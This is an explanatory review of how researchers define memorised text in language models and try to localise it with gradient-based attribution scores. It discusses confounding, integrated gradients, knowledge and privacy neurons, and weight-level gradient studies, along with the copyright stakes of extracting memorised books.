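# Locating memorised content in neural networks with gradient-based attribution, and how confounding distorts the results

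## Memorised text, attribution scores and confounding

Large language models are neural networks trained on a very large collection of documents to predict how a text continues. They sometimes reproduce parts of those documents word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first few characters of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. A short program then fed the model its own output, 50 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and dropped the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on the prompt held only generated text, apart from a chapter heading that the program inserted whenever the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter. The output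 was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

This is an extreme case. The same study tested 200 books on 14 models, sliding a 100-token window along each book and measuring how probable the second 50 tokens were, given the first 50. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least once in a thousand attempts, on average, covered about 96% of the *Harry Potter* volume and 49% of *The Alchemist*, but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

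When a model recites a book, the text must be stored in some form in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because the program has no other source for it. Where in the weights it is stored is much less clear. A passage might depend on a few hundred weights, or on nearly all 70 billion, with each contributing a little and also helping to produce other text. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied this question in GPT-Neo 125M, a model small enough to inspect in detail. Identifying the part of a network responsible for a behaviour is called localisation. The usual tool is an attribution score, a number meant to measure how much one part contributed to an output, but researchers disagree about what a high score means.

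### Two definitions of memorisation

The more common definition rests on extraction. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompt a model with the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and let it produce the next 32 by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable next token. The memorisation score is the share of those 32 tokens that match the original, position by position:

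score = (number of matching tokens) / 32

Only a score of 1 counts as memorised. Stoehr and colleagues apply the same test with 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of continuation.

The test takes little compute and needs only one model, but its results are not always reproducible. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences they sampled from Biderman and colleagues' published list. They suspect small numerical differences between computers, since only a few tokens were wrong. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI model GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, and "pi is 3.14159" with the first 799.

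A model can also complete a text it has never seen, if the text is predictable enough. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens, the model produced the next 10 exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training set. The estimated rate for comparable passages outside it was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 32-token test lies between these lengths, so a little predictable text probably passes it.

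The other definition is counterfactual. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, ask how much worse a model would do on an example x if training had left x out:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. To estimate the averages, the study trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. A news report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Notices about stock options, which a website had generated from a template, scored about 0.04.

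A text can count as memorised under one definition but not the other. GPT-2 can reproduce all of the MIT licence, a standard legal notice that programmers attach to their code, so the licence passes the extraction test. But its counterfactual score stays near zero, because deleting one copy from the training set leaves many others from which the model still learns the text. The reverse can happen with a phone number that appears only once in the training set. If models trained with it get nine of its ten digits right and models trained without it get one, its counterfactual score is 0.8, which is very high, but it fails the extraction test because one digit is wrong. In real data, Zhang and colleagues found that among documents with near-duplicates, the counterfactual score fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), whereas extraction becomes more likely with repetition.

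The choice between extraction and the counterfactual score matters a good deal for localisation. Extraction tests one particular set of weights, which a researcher can then search, whereas the counterfactual score is an average over hundreds of models and doesn't describe any single one. Stoehr and colleagues choose their memorised sequences by extraction, as do Eichin and colleagues, and extraction favours repeated text. One paragraph in the pool Stoehr and colleagues drew from occurs 40,382 times in the training data. The memorised texts in both studies may therefore differ from other texts in ways besides having been memorised.

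### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, of which GPT-Neo 125M has 12. Each layer contains two kinds of component.

GPT-Neo 125M has 12 attention heads per layer, which move information between tokens. Each head compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each some attention, and adds information mainly from the tokens that receive the most. The head's query and key weight matrices determine where the attention goes, and its value and output weight matrices determine what information is moved.

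The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each hidden unit, or neuron, has one activation value per token. Activations change with the text, but weights are the same for all texts and positions, so observing a weight's value can't show whether the model uses it for a particular passage.

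After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. A memorised sequence has a low loss almost by definition.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when a quantity inside the model changes slightly. If the gradient for a weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by roughly 0.002. Training uses gradients to decide which way to move each weight. Attribution methods use them to measure how involved each part of the model is in producing an output.

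Two properties of gradients cause problems for attribution. First, a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, so a neuron whose effect has levelled off can have a gradient near zero even though removing it would ruin the output. Integrated gradients are meant to correct this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline value to the actual one. Second, the size of a gradient depends on how well the model already predicts the next token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's final raw score for the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. As p approaches 1, this gradient goes to zero, and the gradients throughout the network tend to shrink with it.

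### What can receive a score

Researchers assign attribution scores to prompt tokens, neurons, weights and training examples. Scores for prompt tokens indicate which words in the prompt trigger the recitation. In one paragraph that Stoehr and colleagues examined, replacing the single token "email" with a random one shortened the correct continuation by 45 of its 50 tokens, although "email" stood about 20 tokens before the continuation began. Scores for neurons indicate whether a neuron's activity on the text helps to produce the next words, and scores for weights indicate whether the recitation depends on a particular weight. Scores for training examples indicate which documents taught the model to produce the output.

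Answering one of these questions may not help with another. For example, we can know that "email" triggers a passage without knowing where in the weights the passage is stored. But the methods are much the same for all the questions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) groups them into three techniques: changing something and measuring the effect, computing gradients, and fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour. Gradients are popular mainly because they need little computation. Testing the weights of GPT-Neo 125M one at a time would take about 125 million runs, while one forward and one backward pass gives a gradient for every weight.

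### Confounding, and three kinds of evidence

A confounder is a third factor that affects two things and so makes one look like the cause of the other. For example, there are more road accidents on days when more people carry umbrellas, because rain increases both. The number of umbrellas could predict accidents fairly well, but taking umbrellas away would not prevent any.

Memorised sequences differ from ordinary text in several ways. Many occur repeatedly in the training data, their loss is low, and some contain rare tokens such as names and addresses. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that in an ordinary pretrained model it is hard to tell whether the model memorised a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it was repeated in training. The same difficulty affects localisation. Suppose a neuron responds to rare tokens in any text, and memorised sequences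 contain more of them. The neuron will be more active on those sequences, so a score based on its activity will identify it as a site of memorisation, even though the model might still recite every sequence with the neuron set to zero.

Scoring a component by how its activity or gradient varies with memorisation across texts, as in this example, is observational, so any confounder that the researcher has not ruled out could distort the scores. A control set of texts that the model has not memorised helps, but only as far as the controls resemble the memorised texts in other respects. Cooper and colleagues' 2026 study includes a deliberately absurd demonstration in which a chat version of OLMo 2 32B is told to repeat a passage. The model repeats training text very reliably, but it repeats unseen text just as well, so its repetition of training text is not evidence of memorisation.

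Intervention means changing a component and measuring what happens. In ablation, the researcher sets the component to zero or to an average value. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as a memorised opening and an altered version of it, and copies one component's activation from one run into the other to see whether the continuation changes. A large effect shows that the recitation depends on the component, but not that the component holds this passage in particular. Ablating a whole early layer, for example, would stop the recitation along with almost everything else the model can do, so the control set is needed here too. Interventions can also miss a component that can produce the passage, because if another component is also enough to produce it, removing only one of them changes nothing.

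Gradients are hard to classify as interventional or observational evidence. A gradient gives the effect of a very small intervention on one text, without anyone having to carry it out. But inferring from "the loss is sensitive to this weight" that "this weight holds the passage" usually relies on an observational comparison between memorised and other texts.

Retraining changes the training data instead of the finished model. In its simplest form, leave-one-out, the researcher removes one example, trains again from the start and compares the two models. This is the most direct test of whether an example caused a recitation, though it doesn't show where in the network the text is stored. It also takes a lot of compute, and because training involves chance, comparing a single pair of models gives a result too noisy to be very useful. This is why the counterfactual scores were based on 400 models.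 Influence functions use gradients to estimate the result without retraining.

To deal with confounding directly, Wei and colleagues trained a pair of models at each of two sizes, 1 and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted. They randomly chose whether to insert each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Simple passages were therefore no more likely than difficult ones to be repeated often, so a difference in memorisation between the groups can be put down to repetition.

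### Three positions on what the scores measure

Some researchers hold that attribution scores can locate memorised content. Stoehr and colleagues, for example, report that gradients for memorised paragraphs have a recognisable pattern across the layers, and that adjusting only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients makes the model stop reproducing those paragraphs.

Critics reply that the scores largely reflect token rarity, low loss and other properties that correlate with memorisation. If so, a component could score highly on memorised texts without storing any of them.

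Other researchers doubt that a memorised sequence is stored in a single place, because ordinary training spreads it over weights that the model also uses for other text. They think memorised content has a definite location only if the training procedure gives it one.

### Practical stakes

The dispute bears on copyright law, where courts have begun to ask whether a model's weights are themselves a copy of the works it memorised. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that a Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, that the English High Court found the opposite for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and that American courts have not yet faced the question. In the European Union, an advocate general, who advises the Court of Justice, discussed "the trained model in itself" in November 2026, but treated the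 matter as hypothetical in that case and reserved the right to refine his provisional views (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Lemley and Cooper expect American law to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. The outcome would then depend heavily on how extraction is measured. In Cooper and colleagues' 2026 study, Llama 3.1 70B assigned 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* probabilities too high to be explained by predictability, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. If a court did find an infringing copy, it could order the destruction of the whole model, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. A method that reliably found one book in the weights and removed only that book would make a much narrower remedy possible.

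## The case for gradients at the level of neurons

One influential idea is that neural networks store content in their feed-forward layers, with each neuron holding a small item. If so, attribution scores should identify the neurons that hold a given item. Researchers who take this view mostly compute the scores from gradients. They have tested the idea mainly on facts, such as the capital of Ireland, and less often on text that a model has memorised word for word.

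### Feed-forward layers as stores

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, rewrote the feed-forward block as a sum over its neurons. Leaving out constant terms, the output for a token with vector x is:

FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here f is the non-linear function. Each neuron has a key k, its part of the block's first matrix, and a value v, its part of the second. The product x · k is large when the token's vector resembles the key, so the neuron's activation, f(x · k), measures how well the text so far matches the key. The activation determines how much of the value the block adds to its output. For example, one key matched text that ended partway through a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to". On this account, that neuron's value should make the words that usually come next more likely.

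To test the account, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each neuron, they collected the 25 sentence openings from the training set that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of those openings. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the openings often shared only the last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows.

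The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared the top word with the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. Above that, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is far better than chance (0.0004%), but the words still didn't match for nearly all neurons.

Recalling a memorised item also involves many neurons. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it. Even one predicted word therefore usually depends on many neurons, and a 50-token recitation requires 50 predictions. The key-value account has nevertheless remained standard. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing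 parts of language models, still defines a neuron as a pair of key and value weights.

### From a gradient to an integrated gradient

Let F be the output of interest, such as the probability of the correct next token, and let w be a neuron's activation on the text. The simplest score is the gradient, dF/dw. A neuron can have a steep gradient while being barely active, so a common refinement multiplies the two:

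gradient × activation = w × dF/dw

This estimates how much F would fall if the activation dropped to zero. The estimate is exact if F changes at a constant rate between zero and w, but in a neural network F often doesn't.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The researcher chooses a baseline w′ that stands for the absence of the thing being scored, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual value, and averages the gradient along the way:

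IG(w) = (w − w′) × ∫₀¹ F′(w′ + α(w − w′)) dα

The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value. If several quantities move along the path together, each gets its own score, and the scores add up to F at the actual values minus F at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

Suppose a neuron affects the output through F = 1 − exp(−w), and its activation is 3. The output is then 0.95.

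| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | exp(−3) | 0.05 |
| Gradient × activation | 3 × 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 − exp(−3) | 0.95 |

Setting the neuron to zero would reduce the output from 0.95 to 0, so only integrated gradients give the right answer. The neuron is saturated, so its effect has levelled off. Most of the effect builds up while w is between 0 and 2, and a gradient taken at w = 3 misses it. Saturation is a particular worry with memorised sequences because their low loss already makes gradients small.

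In practice, a computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. With 20 equal steps and the gradient taken at the end of each, the example gives 0.88 instead of 0.95. With 100 steps, it gives 0.94. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the correct total.

When only one neuron's activation changes along the path, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of ablating it, so the gradient calculation has no advantage over setting the neuron to zero. It saves computation only when a researcher scales a whole layer of neurons together, because one set of passes then scores every neuron. But the scores then only have to sum to the effect of ablating the whole layer, so individual scores can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function F = min(a, b),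 with a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to a and none to b, although setting b to zero would also reduce the output to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by its mathematical properties. They had looked for an experimental test but could not think of one that would separate the errors of an attribution method from oddities in the model or the altered inputs.

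They applied it to a network's inputs rather than its neurons. With an all-zero vector as the baseline for each word, the scores showed that a question classifier relied on "how many" to predict a numerical answer, and on a spurious cue, the name "charles", to identify a yes/no question. The same calculation can indicate which words in a prompt trigger a recitation, but the baseline is harder to choose for words than for neurons because no real word has an all-zero vector. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens, average vectors and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

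### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, combined the two ideas. They assumed that facts are stored in feed-forward neurons and used integrated gradients to look for them in BERT-base-cased, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. For each fact, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write several differently worded prompts that leave the answer blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __".
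2. For each prompt, score every feed-forward neuron at the blank by integrated gradients, with F as the probability of the correct answer, a baseline of zero and 20 steps.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score for that prompt.
4. Keep only those that pass step 3 for most of the prompts. The required share starts at 70%.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word. Dai and colleagues expected prompts that express the same fact in different words to share the neurons for that fact and few others.

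They ran the procedure on 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, with 253,448 prompts, and found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This small number isn't evidence that facts occupy few neurons, because they adjusted the required share until the average for each kind of fact was between 2 and 5.

They then set the neurons they had found to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31.17%. When they instead used the activation itself as the score to select neurons, zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

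The suppression result is not fully independent of how the neurons were selected. Step 2 selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer when set to zero, so setting them to zero should reduce the answer's probability. The comparison neurons were not selected this way. The probability also fell by less than a third, so BERT could still produce most of it without the selected neurons.

Other results bear more directly on whether the neurons are specific to a fact. Two facts of different kinds shared only 0.09 neurons on average, compared with 1.92 when neurons were scored by activation. Two facts of the same kind shared 1.23, so about 30% of a fact's neurons may belong to something broader, such as capitals in general. Dai and colleagues also tried to erase kinds of fact by deleting the values of the 20 neurons that occurred most often for each kind. They measured the damage by perplexity,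 the exponential of the loss, which rises as a model predicts text less well. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6%, and for all other kinds of fact by 1.1%. The contrast was smaller for people's citizenship, at 36.7% and 4.2%.

Dai and colleagues also collected new sentences from the web. The neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences likely to express the fact and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only its subject. But the blank replaced the answer in the first group and a random word in the second. A neuron that responds whenever the missing word is the name of a city, whichever city it is, could produce the same difference.

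Another experiment changed facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's word vector. BERT then gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases, but never after the same change to random neurons. This shows that the neurons are active on the prompt and can influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that they held the old fact, because the edit writes the new answer into them directly.

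Critics later found that knowledge-neuron scores also pick out neurons for grammar, and that the neurons can change with the phrasing of a prompt.

### From facts to private strings

None of these experiments involved verbatim text, and the procedure may work poorly on it. A model can express a fact in many ways, but it may recite a memorised sequence only after one exact opening. Step 4 would discard a neuron that responds only to that opening, even if the recitation depended on that neuron. The score also applies to a single word, whereas a name or a phone number usually takes several tokens.

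Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, removed the second limitation. They scored each neuron by adding up the relative change in the probability of every token in a private string, which amounts to using the log probability of the whole string as F. They called the highest-scoring neurons privacy neurons and set them to zero. Their main model was BERT-base, trained further on Enron emails. The targets were 20 phone numbers and 20 names that the model had memorised, and 100 randomly chosen sentences.

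For phone numbers, the measure was exposure, which depends on how highly the model ranks the true number among all possible ones. Each one-point drop in exposure puts the true number twice as far down the list. Zeroing 200 neurons reduced average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, equivalent to a fall from 10th place to about 600th. Perplexity on other emails hardly changed, rising from 3.07 to 3.11.

However, a control experiment weakens the result. Exposure fell from 15.54 to 9.78 with the privacy neurons, to 10.75 with neurons chosen by Dai and colleagues' original score, and to 12.48 with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The random neurons therefore achieved slightly more than half the reduction that the privacy neurons did. The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. For numbers that followed "Contact me at" in training, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt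 but only from 13.04 to 12.84 with "You can call me at", so the numbers were still in the model and a different prompt could reach them.

The experiment on 100 sentences comes closest here to testing memorised sequences, and its result is favourable. Zeroing neurons raised BERT's perplexity on those sentences from 2.30 to 3.67 and barely changed it on other emails. But BERT was filling in blanks, not continuing an opening, and Wu and colleagues didn't first check that it had memorised the sentences. The method had little effect on larger batches. For 1,000 phone numbers, zeroing 2,000 neurons reduced exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03.

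*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025) builds on this idea by comparing scores across languages to separate neurons that score highly in all of them from those that score highly in only one.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Prune the Leaky Neurons*, added a control to the score. They trained one model on records containing real names, and a second on the same records with the names masked or replaced by invented ones. For each record that leaked a name, they gave the original to the first model and a version with placeholders to the second, measured the distance between the two models' internal vectors, and used integrated gradients to divide this distance among the neurons. They then repeated the calculation with the placeholder version in both models, and selected neurons that contributed more when the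 real name was present. Unlike the earlier studies, they included attention as well as feed-forward neurons.

An attacker could extract 474 training names from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but only 59 after 1.6% of its neurons were zeroed. When the same number of random neurons in the same layers were zeroed instead, the attacker could extract 489. Zeroing the original 1.6% slightly lowered perplexity on unseen text, while Wu and colleagues' method multiplied it by 258.

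But much of the drop in extracted names seems to come from the model producing fewer names overall. About 8% of the names it produced were from the training data before the change and about 9% after it, which implies that the total fell from roughly 5,900 to 675. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the model ranked 50 candidate names for a gap in a record. The true name came first in 40.9% of cases before the change and 8.6% after it, compared with 21.6% when random neurons were removed instead. So the selected neurons mattered more than others for these particular names, but removing random neurons again produced more than half the effect.

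The location of the selected neurons depended on the data. In Llama 3.1 8B, 73.6% were in the first half of the layers for a set of synthetic records, but 67.0% were in the second half for court cases. Wu and colleagues had found most privacy neurons in the top three layers of BERT. If private strings have a location at all, researchers could not assume it in advance.

### Longer answers and other scores

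In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) extended the knowledge-neuron method to answers longer than a word. They converted each question to multiple choice and scored neurons by their effect on the letter of the correct option, not on the full text of the answer. Their study therefore tests facts and subject knowledge but not recitation.

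Chen and colleagues' results show how much a raw gradient score can depend on neurons that serve many purposes. They changed the selected neurons in Llama-2-7B and divided the effect on the target question by the effect on unrelated questions. For an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method, this ratio was 1.0 on school subjects, meaning that the changes affected unrelated questions just as much. Chen and colleagues then gave less weight to neurons that recurred across many questions and removed the most common ones, some of which simply promoted option letters or words like "the". The ratio rose to 4.4 when they boosted the remaining neurons and 5.6 when they suppressed them.

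Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, asked whether a gradient is necessary at all. Their score is the increase in the log probability of the correct answer when a neuron's output is added to the model's running total at that layer:

score = log p(answer | total with the neuron) − log p(answer | total without it)

This rule needs only one forward pass through the model. It was compared with seven other rules on trivia questions by zeroing the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores under each rule. The table gives the probability of the correct answer after zeroing.

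| Rule for choosing neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation × 1/rank of the answer | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1/rank of the answer | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Size of the value vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation × size of the value vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
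| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Zeroing the most active neurons made the correct answer slightly more likely, which agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that activation is a poor guide to a neuron's importance. The best rules all account for a neuron's effect on the answer, and the differences among the top three are small. None of the eight rules uses gradients, and Yu and Ananiadou left that comparison for future work. Their results therefore support the claim that a few neurons matter a great deal for a fact, but do not test whether gradients are the best way to find them.

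They also found important neurons outside the feed-forward layers. In Llama-7B, attention contributed more than feed-forward layers to answers that named a language, and less to answers that were numbers. Searches limited to feed-forward neurons, such as those by Dai and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, would miss part of what produces the answer.

### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers doubted that neurons are the right unit of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a layer's activity using a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), argues for returning to neurons. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a behaviour, and it is sparse if the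 set is small.

Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring ones. On 40 new pairs, they replaced the activation of each remaining neuron with its average and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They then replaced only the selected neurons' activations to see whether the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons, out of several hundred thousand in the model, were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, which was as compact as the circuits they built from sparse autoencoders. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion about how easily people can interpret feed-forward units.

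Arora and colleagues achieved this improvement with two changes. They scored the hidden neurons instead of the feed-forward block's final output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which treats each non-linear step as a fixed multiplier before taking the gradient. In the earlier example, the output of 0.95 is the activation, 3, times 0.317. If we hold 0.317 fixed, gradient times activation gives 0.95 without averaging over a path. RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost every setting, using one backward pass instead of ten.

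Arora and colleagues also examined how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the group labelled "state" didn't alter the model's top answer, so neurons didn't always do what a plausible label suggested.

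These are tests of grammar and factual recall, and in each case the model has to produce only a word or so. Arora and colleagues did not test a memorised sequence, and a circuit of 200 neurons for one verb is weak evidence of how many a paragraph would need. Their tests also measure whether neurons are enough to produce a behaviour, not whether they hold its content. To check where content is held, a researcher would have to know the right neurons beforehand. One way is to train a text into a few chosen neurons and see whether the scores recover them.

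## The case for gradients at the level of weights

A training text can leave a trace in a model only by changing its weights, so gradients with respect to weights are a natural way to look for memorised text. They also cover the attention heads, which most neuron-level searches left out. Two studies have applied them to memorised sequences in detail. Stoehr and colleagues searched a finished model, GPT-Neo 125M. Eichin and colleagues followed memorised sequences through the training of Pythia, a family of models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints.

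### Gradients in a finished model

Stoehr and colleagues took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens each from the Pile, the English text and code that GPT-Neo was trained on. For each paragraph, they counted how many of the model's 50 continuation tokens were correct before the first mistake. The memorised set contained the 442 paragraphs with all 50 correct, and the non-memorised set contained the 12,422 with 10 or fewer. The remaining 586 belonged to neither. They had already filtered out paragraphs with words such as "license" and "copyright", but the memorised examples they print are still mostly boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and code for web pages.

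They then computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens with respect to the weights. Each layer of GPT-Neo 125M has 50 weight matrices, counting those of the attention heads and the feed-forward block. The score of a matrix was the largest gradient in it, ignoring the sign:

score(matrix) = max |∂L/∂θ| over all weights θ in the matrix

Each matrix's score was averaged over 50 memorised paragraphs and, separately, over 50 non-memorised ones. A single extreme weight can decide a matrix's score, and larger matrices are more likely to contain one, so comparing feed-forward scores with attention scores is risky.

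Memorised paragraphs had smaller gradients overall, as expected from their low loss, but a larger share of their gradient was in the lower layers, in both the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks. In the abstract, Stoehr and colleagues write that memorised paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs do, but in a figure caption they write that these gradients are smaller. The two statements are compatible if the first is about shares and the second about absolute sizes. The comparison with partly memorised paragraphs supports this reading, because the total gradient fell and the lower layers became more prominent as more of the continuation matched. This change was gradual, so the pattern could follow the degree of memorisation or something that varies with it, such as the loss.

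### Changing only the weights with large gradients

To test whether these gradients pointed to weights that mattered, Stoehr and colleagues trained the model further on a contrastive objective, which they adapted from work on image classifiers. Training minimises:

objective = −(loss on a memorised paragraph) + KL(original predictions, new predictions)

The first term makes the memorised paragraph less probable. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it penalises any change in how the model continues a batch of non-memorised paragraphs.

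They selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for this objective, roughly 100,000 weights, and trained only those for ten steps. For comparison, they also trained all the weights and, separately, a random 0.1%. Training only the high-gradient weights removed more of the memorised text than training all the weights, and it disturbed the other paragraphs less. Training the random 0.1% did not remove the memorised text.

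The failure of the random weights is not very surprising, because ten steps on weights with small gradients could hardly have had the same effect as steps on weights with large gradients. The comparison with all the weights is more informative, because changing a much smaller set removed more of the target text than changing all of them.

Although the control paragraphs were also part of the objective, they affected only how the selected weights moved, not which weights were selected. Before any weight has moved, the new predictions are the same as the original ones, so the divergence between them is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero. The selected 0.1% were therefore the weights to which the memorised paragraphs were most sensitive, whether or not other text depended on them just as much. This would explain why the contrastive scores looked much like the plain ones.

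In a second experiment, Stoehr and colleagues tried to replace each memorised continuation with a plausible alternative instead of just removing it. Changing only the high-gradient weights worked about as well as changing the full set, but ten steps achieved less than they had for removal. In both experiments, they found it difficult to change the memorised paragraphs without also changing others.

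### Rare tokens and one attention head

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (counting from zero) stood out in both the plain and the contrastive scores. A separate test on the prompts gave a clue to what this head does. Stoehr and colleagues replaced each of the 50 prompt tokens in turn with a random one and measured how much shorter the correct continuation became. In many paragraphs, a few distinctive tokens accounted for most of the shortening. For example, replacing "Email" shortened the correct continuation by 45 of its 50 tokens. On average, though, replacing a token changed the continuations of memorised paragraphs less than those of non-memorised ones.

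The measure can exaggerate the damage because it stops counting at the first mistake. One memorised paragraph was a sign-up notice for the American magazine *The Nation*. After a change to the prompt, the model began its continuation with "03" where the original has "three actions", then reproduced the rest of the memorised text word for word. The measure counted none of that continuation as a match.

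Head 2 attends mainly to the same kind of distinctive token, such as "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email", while most other heads in its layer attend to punctuation and common words. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens in each prompt by their frequency in the corpus, then added up the attention each rank received from the first generated token. For head 2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97. Because this correlation is between totals over thousands of paragraphs, individual tokens may vary a good deal more than it suggests. The calculation included both memorised and non-memorised paragraphs, so the head seems to pick out rare tokens in any text.

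Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model combines the rare words of a paragraph into a signature and uses it to look up the rest of the paragraph. If so, the head helps look up the text, which may be stored elsewhere. They don't report switching the head off, and their activation patching experiments pointed to other components.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, also suggest that the model looks up and stores memorised text in different places. They propose that a small "trigger" circuit controls whether the model uses memorised content, which is spread more widely through the model. They studied GPT-Neo 125M too, but scored the connections between components, using integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one. In one experiment, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token,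 which either continued a memorised Wikipedia passage or led away from it. Patching 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, reduced how often the model chose the next memorised token from 97% to 12%.

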